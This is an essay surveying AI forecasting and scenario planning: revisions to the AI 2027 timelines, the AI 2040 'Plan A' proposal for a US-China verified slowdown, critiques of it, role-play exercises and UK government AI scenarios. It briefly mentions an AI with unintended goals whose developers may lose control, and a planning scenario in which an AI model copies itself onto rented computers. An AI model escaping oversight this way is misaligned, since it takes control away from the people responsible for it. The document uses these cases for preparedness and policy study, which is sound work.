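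Many people never learned the difference between the authors' most likely year and their median. When the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers reported that the authors had delayed their prediction. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that the authors had never been confident in 2027 and that the newspapers were comparing an old most likely year with new results of a different kind. It also conceded that they had not reported their old medians "very prominently". They added a paragraph on the difference to the scenario's introduction in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

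The authors are right about the statistics, but they are largely responsible for the confusion. They put a year in the title, and a vivid story makes its date seem more certain than it is, which a footnote can't fully correct. A graph of each author's probabilities at the top of the page would have shown readers more of what the team believed.

### How the authors changed their minds

By their own record, Kokotajlo and Lifland often revised their forecasts, in both directions. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly every mental task was 2028. It moved to the end of 2029 by August and to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035, partly because outside critics had found mistakes in the team's forecasting model, and partly because experienced programmers in a METR experiment took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI.

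Then the forecasts became earlier again. These were their medians for an automated coder:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change in April mainly to faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. New models led Kokotajlo to lower his estimate of the doubling time for this length from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to lower his from 5.5 to 4.5. The update also notes that at 65% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in 2028.

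The grade had only a small direct effect on Kokotajlo's forecast. In August, he moved it one month earlier because of the 75% figure. Three other methods had already given him nearly the same answer, and their agreement made him somewhat more confident. He and his colleagues acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

Sharing the grades also did not make the authors' forecasts converge. In August, their medians for an automated coder were still more than two years apart, and Lifland saw a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2070. When a reader pointed out that the two men's forecasts for more advanced AI had not converged either, one of them agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

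On November 5, 2026, METR published an investigation of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been gaining points on a combined set of tests 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the figure could range from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

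Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, compared this with AI 2027. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the additional speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the scenario, AI does not have this large an effect until five months later. AI 2027 had received its worst grade in February on this measure, which was now ahead of the scenario.

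This measure matters most for whether the rest of the scenario will happen, but it should not replace the overall grade, since it is only one measure, at one company, and depends on a guess about the total speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 or 3. If AI's share is still 80%, AI's effect could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6.

It was also a failed prediction. In August, the forecasters' model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast gets a Brier score above 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. The forecasters admitted that the model had been wrong and tested several explanations, but could not firmly establish why.

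Their forecasts changed more than at any time since they published AI 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, all the update's authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Lifland had been glad he had set his original forecast for superhuman coding at 2030, later than the team's model suggested. Less than three months later, he expected something even more advanced by the end of 2027.

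The AI 2027 authors' latest model had almost ruled out the acceleration METR reported. They could see this because they had stated in advance how large a speed-up they expected and how surprised they would be by a larger one. AI 2027 describes a similar acceleration, so a reader who had only the scenario would have seen METR's report as confirmation. The scenario did help its authors recognize why the result mattered, because they had already worked out what might follow from it.

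In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of reactions to the report, Mowshowitz (2026) found that other forecasters also moved their dates after it came out, but many people remained skeptical. The new forecast may be hard to grade. It assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, but the forecasters who made it are urging companies and governments to slow it. If companies do slow down and 2027 passes without automated researchers, the date alone won't show whether the forecast was wrong.

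## What people learned from making and using AI scenarios

Writing AI 2027 helped its authors see why METR's report mattered, but only a handful of people wrote it. Many more have just read AI scenarios, and some have acted them out in exercises. The evidence about writers is the most detailed, because they have published their plans and some of their changes of mind. Most of the evidence about participants comes from the people who ran the exercises, and there is little evidence about readers beyond the fact that they read the scenarios.

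### Testing a policy by writing it out

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* described how to test a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether every government and company in the story has done what best serves its interests. If one of them hasn't, for no clear reason, the policy may work in the story only because the writer was too optimistic. The group thought many proposals for advanced AI would fail this test.

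The group listed six faults in proposals that the method can expose. A proposal may merely appeal to values that nobody opposes, such as "democratic" AI development. It may also rely on a bad analogy, ignore its own consequences, assume that people will act against their interests, contradict itself, or miss the main problem.

Job retraining is the group's example of a bad analogy. Earlier machines displaced workers but also created new kinds of jobs, so it made sense for governments to help people learn new skills. Now suppose AI can do all office work, and a laid-off accountant retrains as an electrician. The scenario writer has to decide how many electricians the economy needs and how long AI researchers will take to build robots that can do the wiring, which people can avoid when they defend retraining in general terms. If the robots take three years, the accountant will need another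 new trade almost as soon as the training ends.

The group gives liability law as an example of a policy that misses the main problem. In AI 2027, an American company has an AI that makes its research 50 times as fast but may have goals its developers did not intend. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The American company may lose control of the AI if it keeps using it, but gives up its lead if it stops. A law that makes companies pay for the harm their AI causes may have prevented some risky products earlier, but it does little to resolve this dilemma.

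The group conceded that liability could work well if the main danger is that criminals misuse AI, because courts could still punish careless companies. The test therefore shows that a policy fails in a particular future. Anyone who rejects the policy for that reason also has to argue that this future is likely, which is a forecast. For modest policies, the group suggested looking for a scenario in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how likely that scenario is and how contrived the story had to be to reach it.

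### The missing technology

The AI Futures Project found one of these faults in its own draft. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They then realized that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to check that the other side had stopped, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added a crash program to develop it earlier in the story, and reported that this also changed what they wanted governments to do now.

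This is probably the clearest example of authors learning from an AI scenario. The writers reported it themselves, but they named a specific mistake and its correction, which is more informative than saying they had learned a lot. Any arms control expert could have told them that rivals need a way to check on each other, so the story probably helped mainly by making them work out the order of events. If a president wants to sign an agreement in January 2029 and the monitoring equipment takes two years to develop, someone has to start work by January 2027, two years before that president takes office. A writer is more likely to notice this deadline when telling a story year by year than when writing an essay in favor of a verified treaty.

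The lesson should also apply in other situations, because monitoring equipment would help with almost any agreement about AI, whenever countries signed it. Some later actions are consistent with the change in priorities. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that he had recently recommended grants to organizations developing the equipment. But an outsider would need a record of the writers' priorities from before the draft to judge how much they changed.

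### What the writers thought it cost

The group also described four drawbacks of the method. Readers can't tell from a story which parts its writers are confident about, so they may argue over details that don't matter. A story also takes longer to read than a list of recommendations. Writers may become more confident while still confused about parts they glossed over. They may also give their scenario too much weight compared with other futures.

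The group thought anchoring was perhaps the biggest risk, and knew that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. To counter this, it recommended outside reviewers, policies that would work in many futures, and several scenarios with different starting points. Reviewers can find gaps in a story, but they may not be able to undo the confidence its author gained by writing it. The group also claimed that scenario scrutiny reduces confusion more than abstract argument does. This is plausible, and the verification example supports it, but nobody has compared similar teams using each method.

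### A recommendation with forecasts inside it

In July 2026 the group published the scenario it had been drafting, AI 2040: Plan A. The launch post, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as an arms control deal, an "old and simple idea" whose details the group tried to work out.

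Rodriguez and Cox (2026) reported the plan's four principles in a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. Governments should buy time by preventing AI from rapidly improving itself. Companies should publish nearly everything about how they train AI. Other companies and countries should be able to catch up, to prevent a monopoly. The process should also be reversible. For example, if the deal collapses, the two sides would destroy the data centers built since it began, so that a new race would not be faster than the old one. Under the plan, AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and these AIs help researchers work out how to make smarter ones safe.

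According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors gave a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A would happen. Kokotajlo thought that even if it did, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%, but that every alternative was worse.

Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of Plan A, explained that the American government makes only good choices in the story, while every other country acts as it realistically would, including by trying to cheat. So readers should not judge the scenario wrong because Congress fails to follow it. Its claims about chips and about how China and companies would respond are forecasts, and people can check some of them without waiting for a deal.

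The easiest estimates to check are about hardware. According to Alexander, the group estimated that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, mostly because the chips are in enormous data centers or appear in sales records. Auditors could test this by choosing chips at random from the manufacturers' records and trying to find them. If the estimate is right, they should fail to find about 15 in a sample of 1,000, and would be unlikely to miss 30 by chance. A real audit would need a larger sample, since chips may go missing in whole shipments.

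A small error in this estimate would matter a lot. If governments could find only 97% of the chips instead of 98.5%, the hidden share would double from 1.5% to 3%. The group calculated that a country hiding 1.5% would need more than a decade to build dangerously powerful AI in secret, which is one reason the plan allows about ten years for safety research. With twice as many hidden chips, that time might be considerably shorter.

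The plan contains other technical estimates that engineers can examine now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports an estimate that training a single leading AI model on ordinary phones and computers would require linking 5–10% of all those in the world today. If the number of devices doubled, the same amount of hardware would be half that share, so the estimate has to be rechecked as people buy more of them. Rodriguez and Cox reported that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. Companies could test that estimate by building a prototype.

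Forecasts about China are harder to check. The authors expected China to agree partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. China's response to a smaller proposal, such as mutual inspection of one data center, would be some evidence, although it might accept that and still refuse the larger deal. Most claims about life after the deal, such as that only 8% of Americans would have jobs by 2036–37, will probably never be tested, because the authors estimate an 80–95% chance that nothing like the deal happens.

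Timing may be the plan's weakest point. A plan can still work when many of its details are wrong, but this one depends on a correct forecast of how much time is left. In the story, presidential candidates debate what to do about AI in 2028, and the winner then acts. If the authors' November forecast of automated researchers in 2027 is right, AI could already be improving itself before the story's president decides. Most of the plan's principles could still apply, but governments would have to follow a different timetable.

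### What critics found

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, objected to the scenario format itself. He argued that a scenario forces readers to accept its assumptions and mixes predictions with wishes. He also argued that its detail makes it seem more coherent than it is, and thought such a comprehensive plan left too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* rejects most of his criticism, but its authors wished they had separated description from recommendation more clearly. They had written a supplement about their assumptions partly to keep the two apart, and they considered the problem inherent in the format.

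They also quoted Eisenhower's saying about plans and planning with approval. They compared Plan A to the plans for the Normandy invasion, which events quickly overtook but which were needed to coordinate the landings. This is a good argument for having a plan, but Eisenhower valued planning for a different reason, that it prepares the people who will have to act. The officers who planned Normandy belonged to the organization that carried it out, whereas the people who wrote Plan A do not run a government or an AI company. If Eisenhower was right, most of the benefit so far has gone to people who will not be making the decisions.

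Krier and the writers also disagreed about how easy it is to make a scenario support a chosen conclusion. Krier said it was "not very hard". The writers replied that it was very difficult, because they often had ideas that seemed good but turned out to conflict with another part of the plan. The answer determines how much it means when a policy passes scenario scrutiny. Suppose 30% of proposed policies are good, and a skilled writer can produce a plausible story for 90% of the good ones. If the writer can also do this for 70% of the bad ones, the chance that a policy with a plausible story is good is

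(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36, or about 36%.

If the writer succeeds with only 30% of the bad ones, the chance rises to about 56%. In the first case, readers learn little from a pass. The AI Futures Project claims only that passing is a minimum requirement, like submitting a blueprint when bidding for a construction contract. Researchers could measure how demanding the requirement is by asking writers to produce stories for policies that experts consider hopeless and having other people judge whether the stories are plausible.

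Other critics used scenarios to argue against Plan A. In a discussion of its launch on the online forum LessWrong, one reader wrote a short scenario about the plan's rule that companies must publish their research. In it, an Indian company publishes a paper that is too vague for others to reproduce. The American regulator has only 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about fish near an ocean data center. By the time the regulator has discussed the paper with India, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. The reader concluded that governments could slow research this way by a factor of two at most, and would do better to control chips and factories, which are physical objects. Like Plan A, the scenario isn't proof, but it describes a specific way the plan could fail, which a general complaint about bureaucracy would not.

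The AI Futures Project had expected companies to do less research into better algorithms if they had to share the results with competitors. In the same discussion, someone reported that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, had partly conceded a related point on a podcast, agreeing that transparency might not be enough to slow this research and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

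The largest change was in the order of events. In Plan A, governments do little of importance until the United States and China make a deal. On August 3, 2026, 25 days after the launch, Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that this was a "possible regret". He now thought serious American regulation should come first, because it would be easier to achieve and would make a deal with China more likely. Two days later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for domestic rules. One would require AI companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research.

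It is hard to tell what caused this change, because critics had examined the plan and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had also just signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. The writers worked on the scenario for about a year before publishing it, and scenario scrutiny evidently did not lead them to this conclusion in that time. They had asked whether each country would follow its incentives once a deal was on offer, but they seem to have thought less about how American politics would reach that point.

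Readers also corrected the new proposals. The writers had said that the government could already require companies to slow down, with "essentially no further preparation". One reader pointed out in a comment to the AI Futures Project that no existing law mentions limits on computing power or AI capabilities, so Congress would probably have to pass a new one. A policymaker who planned to act within weeks would need to know this.

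Authors who publish a scenario may not accept corrections to it. The plan's authors began their reply to Krier with a list of "false representations" of it. One reader counted 16 quotations in the list and thought several were ordinary disagreements, and another called the reply too angry. One of the authors reviewed the list and still considered every quotation misleading, to varying degrees. Writers who have worked on a scenario for a year may find it easier to accept suggestions from people who share their main assumptions. Krier disputed the plan's main assumptions, including how quickly AI would transform the economy.

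### Playing a part

People who take part in an exercise may learn more than readers do, because they have to make decisions themselves. The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise in which each player pursues the goals of an assigned role. The group found this useful because it leads to stories in which everyone follows their own incentives. For example, someone playing China is more likely than a writer working alone to remember that China would look for ways around a treaty. This helps the writers make better scenarios, but it is not evidence that the players learned anything. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives neither the number of players nor any measurement of what they learned.

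A reader of that post objected that real leaders do not reliably follow their country's interests. For example, the reader thought a public insult from China's leader could change American policy without changing either country's incentives. The war games at Newport had a similar weakness, because players on the Japanese side reasoned like American officers. An exercise can reveal sensible moves that the writer missed without preparing anyone for reckless ones.

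The role-play game Intelligence Rising grew out of a survey of ways to explore the future of AI. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) argued that experts in a single field tend to predict poorly and that disagreement among experts can leave an audience unable to act. Avin considered workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools, as long as they were realistic and used data.

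*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) introduced the game, which was meant to show plausible futures and important decision points, educate people, raise awareness, reveal gaps in research and "promote shared visions for beneficial AI". Testing whether it achieved these purposes requires different kinds of evidence. A survey at the end of the day could show that players had come to share a vision, but not that the vision was accurate or that the players would make better decisions.

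*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) later examined what Intelligence Rising could teach people about an AI race. The study was not fully independent, because Avin's earlier survey had led to the game. If most games end in a dangerous race, that may reflect how real governments behave, how the designers wrote the rules or what the players had already read about AI. What happens in a game is also different from what its players learn. To measure learning, researchers could ask players to forecast real events before and after a game, and ask the same questions of similar people who had not played.

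A pilot workshop on "violet teaming" produced more specific results. In cybersecurity, red teams look for weaknesses and blue teams fix them. Violet teaming also considers how people and institutions would use the technology. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes the workshop, which was about AI for detecting diseases in samples from people and the environment. The organizers divided experts into groups of four or five that mixed researchers, security specialists and people who had run government programs. They did not report how many people took part in total.

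Each group followed one imaginary technology through three sessions of about an hour each. The participants first played advisers choosing the most useful AI capabilities for the Department of Defense. They then played attackers trying to misuse what they had chosen, and finally government managers who had to put it into service safely. Moderators took notes and led a short debrief after each session.

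Many people at the time worried that AI tools for biology would help someone design a more dangerous disease. When the groups played the attackers, they found that the particular tools they discussed would make such a plan slower and more complicated. They worried more that an attacker could flood the detection system with false alarms to hide a real attack. One group suggested that officials telephone the laboratory to confirm any alarming result. In another case, policy experts explained that the agency in the scenario had no legal authority to carry out a proposal, so participants revised it.

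The organizers' notes show that participants changed their proposals during the day, which is better evidence than a survey asking whether they found the workshop valuable. But the organizers judged the results of their own workshop and measured nothing before or after it. The policy experts might also have pointed out the legal problem in an ordinary meeting, in which case the benefit came from inviting them, not from the role-play. A later workshop could test this by having some groups of similar experts discuss the technology without roles, then asking outside reviewers to compare the proposals without knowing which groups wrote them. Batalis and colleagues also called for more evidence.

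An exercise also helps only if the participants later face a similar decision or can pass on what they learned. The officers who played war games at Newport later commanded the fleet. An AI exercise for students or researchers may teach them a lot without affecting what happens in a crisis, unless some of them later advise a president or run an AI company.

### What officials do with scenarios

The British government has written AI scenarios for its own officials. Its science office prepared the first set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts, published it in April 2025 and updated it in June 2026. For the original set, the team chose five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it. It gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible combinations. The team removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and experts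 voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) states that its scenarios are not predictions and gives them no probabilities. The scenarios leave out anything the British government might do, so that officials can test policies against them. For example, a department could test a retraining program. The program could work well in "Augmented Growth", where AI creates many new jobs. In "Transformation Economy", AI does most tasks without human involvement, so there may be few jobs to retrain for. Officials could then decide what to watch for and when to switch to a different policy.

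The foreword says that departments have used the earlier scenarios to stress-test policies, but it does not name a policy that changed as a result. The report also says the scenarios are in regular demand. This is encouraging, since officials cannot learn from scenarios they ignore, but Shell's strategy reviews were also popular, and their methods soon disappeared. Departments could provide better evidence by recording a policy before the test, then what they changed and why.

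Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argued that AI scenarios remain underused because nobody turns them into a list of what a government must be able to do. They thought the British scenarios described possible worlds but did not focus on what governments would need in order to respond. This is compatible with the government's account, because officials can discuss a scenario in many workshops without deciding who would act if it happened.

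One example is a scenario in which an AI model copies itself from a company's computers to rented ones. Officials can ask who would notice if this happened today, which agency would be responsible, and which law would let that agency order the computers shut down. They can discover that no agency is responsible without knowing how likely the event is.

The researchers planned to cover four kinds of threat, including loss of control over AI and cyberattacks. For each, they would write scenarios for all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone caused the harm intentionally. They would then rate whether each government capability would be available, necessary and effective in each scenario. In a pilot, they rated 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each. Coordination within and between governments ranked near the top under most of the rules they tried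 for setting priorities. They considered this ranking preliminary. It should carry little weight because the team assigned the ratings itself.

This approach still needs some forecasting, though less than Plan A does. Suppose one capability would help in 20 of 32 scenarios and another in 8. A government that counts scenarios will buy the first. But if those 8 scenarios together have a 70% chance of happening, and the first capability would help in none of them, the second is the better purchase. Counting every scenario equally means assuming that they are equally likely or equally important. Mengesha and colleagues tried to reduce bias by choosing the features before collecting the scenarios, and noted that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an American planning set were about terrorism.

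Besides a list of capabilities, officials need a budget and a deadline for each one, and someone has to check that it works. Exercise Cygnus also produced a list, and Britain had still not finished the first item when COVID-19 arrived.

### Persuading readers and teaching them

Rodriguez and Cox reported that millions of people had read AI 2027, including the American vice president, JD Vance. That is a remarkable audience for a small research group, but reading a scenario is only the first step toward learning from it. Vance may have rejected it, or it may have reinforced an opinion he already had. To show that it affected policy, someone would have to identify a decision he made differently because of it. For the scenario to have improved policy, that decision would also have to be better than the one he would otherwise have made.

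A scenario persuades readers if it moves their beliefs toward the author's view, but they learn from it only if their judgment improves. Suppose readers give a certain kind of event a 20% chance before reading a scenario and a 40% chance afterward. If such events happen 35% of the time, the readers have learned something, because the average penalty in their Brier scores for stating the wrong probability falls from 0.0225 to 0.0025. If such events happen 20% of the time, the readers have been persuaded just as much but haven't learned, because the penalty rises from 0 to 0.04.

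The AI Futures Project openly intends Plan A to persuade. Kokotajlo called it a "vehicle" for the group's policy recommendations. People who believe they have found a good policy should try to convince others, but wanting to persuade also gives them reasons to leave things out. According to Alexander, the group removed its ideas about who would own distant galaxies from the main story because it worried that those ideas would put off officials in Washington. They are still in the supplements, and removing them probably made the story easier to follow. But writers could also leave out a doubtful assumption that the plan depends on, and readers would find that omission much harder to notice.

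Even with these omissions, the persuasion may not work on everyone. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader wondered who such scenarios were for and suspected that much of Plan A was too strange to convince politicians. The AI employees' letter, which appeared a few weeks after Plan A and asked for something similar, looks like successful persuasion, but its signers may have been responding to the same developments that prompted the plan.

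De Geus would probably have expected readers to learn much less than writers, because readers have not worked out the conclusions for themselves. Plan A's writers discovered that the plan needed verification technology when their draft stopped making sense. Readers see only the finished version, which already includes a program to develop that technology. They can easily agree that the program is a good idea without understanding how much of the plan depends on it.

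Readers can get closer to the writers' experience by trying the method. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, said he would assign AI 2040 to his students and ask them to apply scenario scrutiny to their own ideas. Officials could apply it to a policy they are responsible for. This would take much longer than reading a summary, but they would be more likely to find where their policy depends on another agency, a missing law or a rival's cooperation.

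Publishing a plan also lets strangers find its mistakes, a benefit that de Geus's argument does not cover. Some readers did this when they wrote about understaffed regulators and missing laws. Such corrections can improve the plan even if most readers learn little from it. Only participants can object to a private exercise, and the British government kept its first AI scenarios unpublished for about two years.

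A published plan may also be useful in a crisis. Alexander cited the economist Milton Friedman's view that major political change happens only in crises, and that people with a plausible plan ready get to shape it. The pandemic bill that British officials drafted after Cygnus is a small example. The draft could help even if some ministers had not learned from the exercise themselves, as long as it was sound and someone knew where to find it.

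However, officials who adopt an existing plan in an emergency have little time to check it. They may choose it because it is the most detailed one available, even if it overestimates how many chips inspectors can find or how willing China is to cooperate. The plan's writers know why they made each assumption, so they can discard a wrong one and start again. Officials who know only the finished plan depend more on its being right, so someone needs to audit the chip estimates and test the monitoring equipment before the crisis begins.
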